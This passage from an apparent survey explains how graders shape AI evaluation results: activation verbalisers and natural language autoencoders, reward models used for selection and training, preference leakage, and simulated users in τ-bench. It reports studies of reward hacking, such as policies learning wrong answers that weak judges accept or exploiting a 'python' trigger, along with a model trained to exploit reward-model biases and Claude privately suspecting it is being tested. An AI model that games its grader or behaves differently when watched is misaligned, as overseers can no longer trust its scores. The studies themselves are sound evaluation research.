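Neither measure separately counts the predictions that an explanation makes worse. The 24.0-point uplift from Llama's reasoning came from 332 predictions that improved and 43 that got worse, out of 1,204. Mayne and colleagues found that after 5–15% of explanations, all five simulators made a wrong prediction. These cases matter most to someone who relies on explanations to anticipate a model's harmful decisions.

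Explanations are easier to compare when the same simulators read them. The five simulators' rankings of the 18 models agreed at 0.75, where 1 means identical rankings. Agreement between panels of four simulators was higher, at 0.95, although any two of these panels share three members. A fixed panel can therefore rank explanations fairly consistently, but replacing its members with stronger simulators could still shrink the measured gains.

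## Models that put activations into words

A *verbaliser* is a model that turns another model's activations into text. Its descriptions could reveal things that never appear in that model's output, such as a suspicion that researchers are testing it. But a verbaliser is itself a language model, so a correct answer may come from its own knowledge instead of the activations.

Researchers run text through the *target model*, the one they want to understand. They copy its activations at a chosen layer and insert them into the verbaliser's prompt, in place of the numbers that would normally represent a word. The verbaliser then writes a description or answers a question.

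Suppose the target is given the text "United States", and the researchers ask the verbaliser for the currency and get the answer "dollar". The target may already have recalled the dollar, so that its activations contained it, or the activations may have contained only the country's name and the verbaliser supplied the currency. The answer is right either way, but if the verbaliser supplied it, the researchers haven't learned whether the target can recall the currency.

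### A reader that sees only the text

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two methods to see how much information verbalisers add beyond the input text. Patchscopes inserts the activation of a single token into an ordinary language model. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations of every token and trains the verbaliser to answer questions about them. In both methods, the verbaliser started as a copy of the target model. The baseline was another copy that read the input text and the question but received no activations.

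The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Target model | Text alone | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Patchscopes scored lowest even though it had the most attempts at each question. It produced one answer for each layer of the verbaliser, and a question counted as correct if any of them was right. With Llama, LIT scored significantly higher than the text on athletes' sports and positions, but significantly lower on foods' countries of origin.

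A high score on these questions is therefore not evidence that a verbaliser has found anything beyond what is in the input. LIT must still have used the activations to identify which country or athlete the question was about, because it wasn't given the text.

Li and colleagues tested whether that would be enough by training a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations. They gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama, which answered the questions without seeing any activations. It averaged 0.64 across the six kinds of question, the same as LIT. A verbaliser could therefore reach LIT's score by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

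Replacing the verbaliser can also sharply lower the score. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it averaged about 0.08, while Llama scored 0.61 reading the same layer. The activations were identical, so the gap is a grader effect. It reflects the difficulty of reading another model family's activations more than what Llama knows.

### People who don't exist

To separate what the two models had learned, Li and colleagues needed facts that only the target had been trained on. They invented people, gave each one a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game, and trained the target on their biographies. In the original version, these details fitted stereotypes about the person's name. A shuffled version broke that link, and a fantasy version used made-up names and details.

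In the original version, LIT identified the right country 72% of the time, but the name often suggested the answer. In the shuffled version, it was right 3% of the time, and the verbalisers' answers matched the old stereotypes more often than the facts the target had learned. Given a Japanese name, for example, a verbaliser might answer "Japan" even if the target had learned "Brazil". In the fantasy version, both methods scored zero on all six details, including country, although a separate check confirmed that the target had learned them.

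The researchers then reversed the test by training verbalisers on fantasy biographies and giving them activations from an ordinary Llama that had never seen the biographies. An accurate verbaliser would have found none of the biographical details, but these gave answers that matched the biographies 12–50% of the time, depending on the method and the detail. Each detail had at most ten possible values, so some of the matches were probably lucky guesses, but even those attributed information to the model that it didn't contain.

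These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and mostly tested question answering. A score of zero doesn't prove that the activations lacked the information, since a differently trained verbaliser might have found it. But the reversed test shows how switching to a verbaliser that knows more facts can raise the score on the same activations without teaching researchers anything more about the target.

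### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Invented biographies give researchers an answer key. Normally they have none, because nobody knows what an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for one. In their method, which the AI company Anthropic published in May 2026, a verbaliser describes an activation, and a second model, the *reconstructor*, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The two models together form a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). Its score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

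FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the real activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average activation would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If activations have an average squared distance of 10 from their mean and the rebuilt ones have an average squared error of 3, the FVE is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

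Both models start as copies of the target, but a copy can't describe activations without training. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read short texts and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the guesses, which gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor kept learning from the new descriptions. The finished autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8.

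The reconstructor is the grader here, and it improves during training along with the descriptions it grades. A rising FVE can therefore come from more informative descriptions, a better reconstructor or both. The formula doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. In early runs without Claude's guesses, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

An FVE of 0 is also a very low baseline. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the input text instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. The autoencoder they compared it with scored about 0.8, so quoting a few words of the input could account for most of that score. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses a measure that works like normalised gain, but its baseline is chance-level reconstruction,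 so it still gives credit for quoting the text.

### False descriptions with nearly the same score

In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to test whether an autoencoder needs true descriptions. One started from Claude's normal guesses, and the other started from descriptions in which they had told Claude to make every statement about the text false.

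They then checked the descriptions of 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split each description into claims and judged whether each claim was true of the text. The researchers called true claims "plausible", because a claim can fit the text without accurately describing the model's processing.

| Starting descriptions | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims after |
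|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from false descriptions almost caught up with the normal one in fraction of variance explained (FVE), but 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Reinforcement learning raised the normal autoencoder's FVE while cutting its share of plausible claims by almost two thirds.

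The researchers suggested two explanations. One is that a few true details account for most of the FVE. For an advertisement about arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude invented an origin in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages but still quoted the text's last word, "wheat", correctly. It nearly always got the last word right, even when it wrote falsehoods. In a side experiment, an autoencoder that started only from the part of each guess that concerned the last word reached an FVE of 0.67.

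The other explanation is that the false claims work as a code. They usually stay close to the topic, so a reconstructor can learn which falsehoods go with which texts. For example, if descriptions of craft advertisements often mention Portuguese villages, that detail helps the reconstructor identify a craft advertisement.

Training did remove content that carried no information. In another run, every starting description ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training steps, because words that appear in every description can't help the reconstructor tell activations apart. A false claim that changes with the text can help, so it can survive training.

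This was one small, fairly old model, and the researchers used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic had used for it. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more accurate, with 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details judged plausible. But its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen autoencoder.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether reconstruction can expose a false detail. The test used the reconstructor to compare the autoencoder's description of each activation with alternatives. The original description beat descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat a fluent copy with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time. Chance is 50%, and with 35 comparisons the difference could be luck. For this autoencoder, reconstruction reliably showed which activation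 a description belonged to, but gave little indication of whether the description's details were true.

More training can also raise the FVE while making descriptions less useful. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, scores on every evaluation rose during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions revealed less about when a book was written or how the model had solved a math problem.

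Bazzani and Mossing tried an obvious remedy, penalising false claims, with Claude as the judge. When they applied the penalty throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims, partly because they became vaguer. Applying it only for the last 50 steps improved accuracy with little loss elsewhere, although the descriptions became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had artificially added to the activations.

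### Evidence that the descriptions do inform

Besides measuring reconstruction, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests with known answers on autoencoders for three Claude models. Scores rose during training, though some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test. They acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five tests. The results are useful for comparing autoencoders, but they don't show that a verbaliser finds anything a reader of the text would miss.

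They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was not relying on exact wording. This check would not catch a code made of false statements, because a good paraphrase keeps the falsehoods.

The descriptions can also be tested by intervening on the target model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, the description of its activations suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed every "rabbit" in the description to "mouse", edited related words to match, and reconstructed activations from both the original and edited versions. When they added the difference between the two to Claude's activations, the rhyme changed about half the time.

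The edit might have produced a mouse whatever Claude had planned, because it pushed Claude towards mice. A second experiment partly addresses this objection. The user asked for an odd number, but Claude's instructions implied a reward for even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made Claude give odd numbers more often, and a random change to the activations had less effect.

Giving different target models the same text shows more clearly whether a verbaliser's information comes from the activations or the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the same prompt to three models that had been trained to hint at different secret words without saying them. A verbaliser trained only on the original model from which all three were made gave a different answer for each. If it had only recovered the text, the answers should have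 been the same. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) had a verbaliser describe how a secret-word model's activations differed from the original model's, and recovered the word for most of the models.

Anthropic also tested whether an AI auditor could discover why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. The developers had trained this model to exploit known biases in reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the research, reports that the auditor, which had no access to the training data, found this hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts with an autoencoder and in under 3% without one.

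In this audit, unlike in the secret-word test, the verbaliser began as a copy of the model with the hidden motive. It may therefore have described the motive using knowledge in its own weights instead of information in the activations. That may not matter to an auditor who only wants to discover the motive, since this knowledge also came from the target. But success in the audit can't establish that the verbaliser reads activations accurately.

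The descriptions also suggested that Claude often suspected a test without saying so. Signs of this suspicion appeared on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations. They became more common when researchers strengthened Claude's internal representation of being tested, and tended to become less common when the prompts were more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that these changes show that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as a measure of how strongly Claude believed it was being tested.

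### What the transcript already reveals

An auditor investigating a strange response can usually read the conversation. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how much information activation-reading tools add beyond the transcript. Three of these researchers had also worked on Anthropic's autoencoder paper.

The CHIVE system searches real conversations for unexpected behaviour and edits the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it wrongly gave the output range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. After CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

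In the evaluation, a predictor model reads the transcript and a proposed edit, then estimates how likely the edit is to change the behaviour substantially. It can also query one of three tools: an autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or an *activation oracle*, which is a verbaliser that answers specific questions. Uplift is the improvement over the predictor's score with the transcript alone.

The table covers 1,294 predictions about Gemma. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to an edit that mattered than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

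| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

None of the tools gave any uplift, including for a second target, Qwen3-8B. The autoencoder lowered the scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 by less than 0.01, but it lowered Gemini's by 0.139. All three predictors had the same autoencoder, so its apparent harm depends heavily on how the predictor selects and interprets the descriptions.

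The tools did influence the predictions. With the autoencoder, Opus 4.8 was more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't. The descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but in a sample of 479 edits that had an effect, they stated the causal link for only three.

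Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with earlier audits to where the cause of the behaviour appears. If training has given a model the secret word "moon", a description may mention the moon during a conversation about tax, which immediately looks suspicious. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is often already in the transcript, as with Gemma's parameter names, so a description that mentions it gives the predictor no new information.

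The descriptions may be true even though they gave no uplift over the transcript. Even a perfect description might not have helped, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. All three predictors were very capable models, and a weaker one might have benefited. In a separate part of the study, models learned to explain their own behaviour, and their explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones.

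In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an activation oracle also did poorly on a simpler task, predicting which of two answers a model was about to give. It scored 0.55, where guessing would again score 0.5.

Verbalisers can also suggest explanations for researchers to test. Anthropic's paper described four such cases. In one, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, and the autoencoder's descriptions led researchers to training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues gave older Claude models a description of each behaviour, without its cause or any activations. In every case, the cause was among the model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The autoencoder may well have prompted the original discoveries, but these cases don't show that anyone needed it to think of the explanations.

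Prior knowledge can also be a problem for research agents. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found signs that their agent had memorised at least one published analysis it was supposed to rediscover.

### When the descriptions beat the text

Bazzani and Mossing found a case in which a model did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself. They chose three facts about writers that a model might use to predict the next word but struggle to state: a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. After they removed documents that gave the answer away, Qwen3-8B tried to identify each fact from either the text or descriptions of its activations at four to eight points in the text.

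Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the questions. Li and colleagues found the opposite with questions about currencies and sports, which were easy to answer from the text. The Qwen result suggests that the verbaliser can extract information that Qwen doesn't report when asked directly.

However, the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the activations from that of the verbaliser's training. The verbaliser began as a copy of Qwen, then learned from descriptions that a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote after reading the texts. That training may have taught it to notice clues about writers. A copy of Qwen with similar training that describes the text directly would be a useful extra baseline.

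Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone than Qwen did with either source. The same descriptions could therefore improve Opus's results far less, and an evaluator who switched the reader from Qwen to Opus could conclude that the autoencoder had become useless. For more capable models, Bazzani and Mossing recommend choosing new facts that the audited model can't reliably state.

The relevant baseline depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone who only wants to identify an essay writer's native language should give the essay to Opus. But Opus's success shows only that the essay contains clues to the language, not whether Qwen detected them.

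## Reward models that select or train the outputs they score

Replacing a judge changes only the score an answer receives, but replacing a reward model can also change the answer. The reward model's scores determine which of several drafts the user sees, or what the policy (the model that writes the drafts) learns to write.

### Choosing the best of four drafts

In *best-of-n selection*, a policy generates n answers to the same question, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Suppose a policy is right 30% of the time and generates four independent answers to each question. Picking one at random gives a correct answer 30% of the time, and picking with a perfect reward model gives one 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴).

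Now suppose the reward model is a checker with a true-pass rate of 90% and a false-pass rate of 20%. The system picks at random among the drafts the checker accepts, or among all four if it accepts none. Out of 100 drafts, 30 are right and 70 are wrong, and the checker accepts 27 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones. An accepted draft is therefore right 27 times in 41. Of the 59 rejected drafts, 3 are right. The checker rejects all four drafts on about 12% of questions (0.59⁴), so the share of correct final answers is

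(1 − 0.59⁴) × 27/41 + 0.59⁴ × 3/59 ≈ 0.58

The score has almost doubled without any change to the policy. A better checker, with a false-pass rate of 5%, would raise the score to 69%. Even unlimited drafts wouldn't make up for the weaker checker, whose choices would still be right only 27 times in 41, or 66%. Extra drafts also help less in practice, because real drafts are less independent than these: a policy tends to get the same questions wrong each time.

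The reported score is even further off if the checker also grades the final answers. The weaker checker accepts at least one draft on 88% of questions, so the reported score would be 88% when only 58% of the answers are right. With the better checker, it would be 77% when 69% are right. Upgrading the checker would therefore lower the reported score while raising the true one. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) shows a related problem in image generation. It compares eight reward models for guiding the search for a good image, and each model's metric was highest when that same model guided the search.

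### A small policy with a large reward model

Best-of-n is a form of *test-time scaling*, which means using more computing power to answer a question rather than to train the model. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested test-time scaling on competition mathematics, using reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters that scored each step of a solution. In some methods, the reward model only selected among finished solutions. In others, it also selected which partial solutions the policy should continue, so it influenced what the policy wrote.

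| Policy | Reward model | Score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | none | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | none | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | size not stated (1.5B–72B) | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | none | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7B | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72B | 91.0 |

The 1B policy beat the 405B model, but it had a budget of 512 samples and a reward model larger than itself. A 32B model also extracted the policy's final answers, because some were not in the required format. On the harder AIME24 problems, the 1B policy scored 10.0 and the 405B model scored 23.3.

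Some of the improvement needed no grader, since taking the most common of the policy's own answers raised the 1B policy's score from 26.0 to 39.0 and the 7B policy's from 76.8 to 83.6. The 3-point difference between the two Qwen reward models does come from the grader, though partly through its influence on the drafts.

With some poor reward models, Llama 3.1 8B did worse than a majority vote of its own answers. One problem asked for the smallest multiple of 30 that can be written with only the digits 0 and 2. The policy answered 660, which contains a 6, when guided by one 8B reward model, but found the correct answer, 2220, when guided by another of the same size.

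Researchers can isolate a selector's effect by keeping the candidate answers fixed. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) did this with 32 answers to each puzzle in Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. On puzzles with both right and wrong candidates, a majority vote chose a wrong answer 24.7% of the time, while a new selector did so 3.1% of the time. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026), a new selector improved accuracy on difficult mathematics by up to 6% when choosing among 64 answers.

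A shared selector can also hide differences between policies. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o filtered 64 answers per problem, using the same rule as the checker above. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 27B led Gemma 2 9B by 10.3 points before filtering and by 2.5 points afterward.

The gap shrank because a stronger policy's mistakes are harder to detect. As the checker, Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3 32B. A laboratory that upgrades its policy but keeps the same selector may therefore see only part of the improvement. Upgrading the selector doesn't always help. With strong policies, and on the easiest and hardest problems, GPT-4o was little better than Qwen2.5 7B.

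### What a policy learns from its grader

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to each question and the reward model scores them. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The policy's answers still reflect this change after training, when the reward model is no longer present.

A policy can acquire real knowledge in this way. If it explains an accounting rule correctly in one answer out of four, a reward model that has learned the rule can train it to do so nearly every time. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) trained the same 0.5B policy with eight reward models and compared the results with the untrained policy. The policy trained with the largest reward model, which had about 4 billion parameters, won 70.0% of comparisons. With a randomly initialised reward model, it won 55.8%, so not all of the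 gain came from what the reward models had learned.

A policy can also learn to produce errors that its grader accepts. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on GSM8K grade-school mathematics problems, using judges that were given no reference answer. The table shows a 0.5B policy's results on 200 new problems before and after 150 training steps.

| Judge used in training | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
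|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

With the weakest judge, the policy's apparent score rose to 100% while its real accuracy fell by almost three quarters. Even the 7B judge accepted fluent but wrong answers. In one, a larger policy correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

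As a control, Wang used the answer key as the reward, which raised the accuracy of a 1.5B policy by 5.4 percentage points. No judge produced an average gain above 4 points. The 0.5B policy didn't clearly improve even with the answer key, so its lack of progress can't be blamed on the 7B judge. But the answer key did not cause the large drops seen with the weaker judges.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors shrink the average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers to TPR − FPR, just as they shrink the differences between subjects' scores. Correct answers still receive a higher reward on average if TPR exceeds FPR, so random errors mostly slow learning. In one of the studies, researchers reversed the reward on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5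 7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the errors.

A consistent error is much more dangerous because the policy can learn to trigger it. In another study, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy on arithmetic problems fell to 0.6%, versus 85.6% with a correct checker. A trigger that worked only half the time did not have this effect.

### Training reward and reference reward

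In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy's reward can depart from its quality. They used a 6B reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimised a 1.2B policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the 6B model.

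The smaller model's score kept rising, but the reference score rose and then fell. This is *over-optimisation*. The reference score R followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from where they started. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n, R peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 drafts, and it also predicted the results for samples of 60,000.

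Luck explains part of the gap between the two scores. Suppose the reward is an answer's true quality plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point above average in quality, because selecting for high scores favours lucky errors as well as good answers. Luck alone would slow the rise in quality but never reverse it. Quality falls only if optimisation also finds answers that the reward model systematically overrates.

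Larger reward models led to higher reference scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found over-optimisation in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues found a similar pattern with current methods in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge that awarded points from a rubric. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the reference, using the same rubrics.

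Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the policy's newly earned points all three panel members rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B improved until the end of training. The researchers trained only one policy for each setting, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

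A stronger judge couldn't correct a flaw in the rubric. Using the rubric, the panel's three models preferred the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model on 85.8% of medical questions. When the same models judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and training had made the answers longer and more complete but less accurate.

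### Why a more accurate reward model may teach more slowly

Researchers usually measure a reward model's accuracy as the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. This measure ignores how far apart the scores are. Suppose answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. A reward model that scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 ranks them perfectly but pushes the policy only weakly towards A. One that scores them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 puts B and C in the wrong order but pushes the policy strongly towards A.

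Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that this can matter more than accuracy. They considered the variance of the rewards over the answers a policy is likely to write. The minimum training time for a given improvement grows in proportion to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum is 10 times longer, however accurate the ranking.

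They tested the idea by training Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, with six reward models. One ranked every pair correctly, but they had compressed its scores to reduce the variance. The policy improved more slowly with this reward model than with less accurate ones. After one pass through the training questions, improvement correlated with variance at 0.83 and with accuracy on the policy's own answers at −0.28. The strongest correlation, 0.94, was with an average of variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on other models' answers too. These correlations come from only six cases, including the one built to demonstrate the effect, and another reward model supplied the "true" quality scores.

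Accuracy still matters in longer training, where inaccurate reward models are more likely to cause over-optimisation. It also matters in best-of-n selection, where a perfect ranking always gives the best candidate, however far apart the scores are. A more accurate reward model can therefore improve selection but produce a worse policy within a fixed training budget. The best reward model for training also differed from one policy to another, so a benchmark score isn't enough to decide which one a laboratory should use.

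### Judges related to the training data

A policy can also pick up a judge's preferences without being trained on that judge's scores. Developers often train a new model on answers written by a stronger one, and evaluators may then use the stronger model, or a close relative, as the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the resulting bias in *Preference Leakage*. It differs from self-preference because the judge is grading its "student" rather than itself.

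GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B (a "student") on each model's answers, then had the original models (the "teachers") judge pairs of students. The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate with both teachers, as a fraction of that average. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges, its average is 50%, and 60% exceeds that by a fifth, or 20%. The final score is the mean of the two students' results.

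Leakage was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% when they came from older series. Leakage was 5.2% when the teachers only chose between pairs of the student's answers instead of writing answers for it to imitate.

Much of the preference seems to come from style. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges couldn't reliably identify their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82.4% of the time.

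Comparisons with human labels are stronger evidence that a judge is wrong than a positive leakage score, which can arise when two judges have different but reasonable tastes. When GPT-4 compared models trained on its outputs with other models, its rate of wrongly preferring the related model was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of wrongly preferring the rival.

### When the policy deserves the credit

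A claim about a whole system may include the reward model's contribution. If a company offers a service in which a 7B policy writes solutions and a 72B reward model selects among them, customers benefit from both models, so the company can fairly report 91.0 as the system's score. It can't fairly attribute that score to the 7B model alone, which scores 76.8 with one answer and 83.6 with a majority vote. The company should name both models and report how many solutions the policy wrote.

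A selector can raise a policy's score even when the policy knows nothing, so writing the selected answer isn't enough to earn the policy credit for the score. If a policy guesses at random on questions with four options, at least one of four independent guesses will be right 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴), and a perfect selector would turn those guesses into a score of 68%. The share of questions with at least one correct draft, known as pass@4, is a fact about the policy, but it measures whether the policy can produce a correct answer, not whether it can recognize one.

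Even a claim about the whole system is fair only if the selector would be available in real use. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) compares selectors for programming problems, from no filter to the complete set of tests that determines the final score. Users can run the public tests that come with a problem, but not the private ones. Selecting with the private tests shows the best result the drafts allow, but users could not obtain that result.

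Sometimes the policy and the grader are the same model. For example, DeepSeek-V4 acts as its own reward model during training, according to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026). If a model chooses between its own drafts, its score can fairly include its skill at choosing as well as answering, but a comparison with another model should allow both the same number of drafts.

A policy keeps what it learns in training after the grader is removed, so the improvement is the policy's own even if the knowledge came from the grader. Confirming that improvement requires a grader that doesn't share the reward model's errors. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses GPT-OSS-20B to train some of its policies and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B to evaluate them. The larger model may catch many of the smaller one's mistakes, but the results on preference leakage are a reason to add a judge from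 another model family.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* also compares each reward model with two controls, training with random rewards and training with an answer key. The gain over random rewards shows how much the grader's judgments contributed to the policy, and the gap between the reward model's result and the answer key's shows how much a better grader might add.

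## Simulated users and automated auditors

A reward model changes a policy's outputs by selecting among them or by training the policy. A simulated user changes an agent's outputs during the test, because the agent responds to what the user says. An automated auditor has more influence, since it also invents the situation.

### One return, two customers

τ-bench, released in 2024, is the original version of the customer service tests described earlier, and covers an online shop and an airline. Besides checking the final state of the company's database, a program checks that the agent gave the customer any required information. No model marks the conversation, so a judge's errors don't come into it, but the simulated user can still determine whether the agent passes.

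In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recorded a person and GPT-4o each playing the same customer, who wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the person typed only a name and ZIP code. The agent couldn't find the account and asked again. When it asked which order the purifier was in, the person wasn't sure. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full sentences and took three turns. It confirmed that it wanted to return only the purifier, gave the order number and asked for the refund through PayPal.

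Suppose a weaker agent never asks how to pay the refund and sends it to a credit card unless told otherwise. If the customer mentions PayPal without being asked, the agent passes because the customer has supplied information it should have asked for. If the customer only answers questions, the same agent fails.

An incompetent customer can have the opposite effect. If the customer mistakenly confirms a return of the whole order, even a careful agent will leave the database in the wrong state. Some simulated users make worse mistakes. In a phone support test in *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026), a simulated user announced that a picture message had gone through, although the last check had failed. An agent that believed this would close the case without fixing the phone.

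### Replacing the user and keeping the agent

To measure this grader effect, researchers keep the agent and the tasks the same and rerun every conversation with a new user. They can't hold the agent's outputs fixed, because a different user leads to a different conversation.

Jain and Sandhu tested GPT-5.5 as the agent with seven models simulating the user, on 375 tasks from newer versions of τ-bench. The agent's average success rate across the four kinds of task ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on which model simulated the user.

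| Tasks | Lowest success rate (user) | Highest success rate (user) |
|---|---|---|
| Phone support (114) | 83.3% (Gemma 26B) | 96.5% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| Airline (50) | 64.0% (GPT-5.4 mini) | 92.0% (Qwen3.6 35B) |
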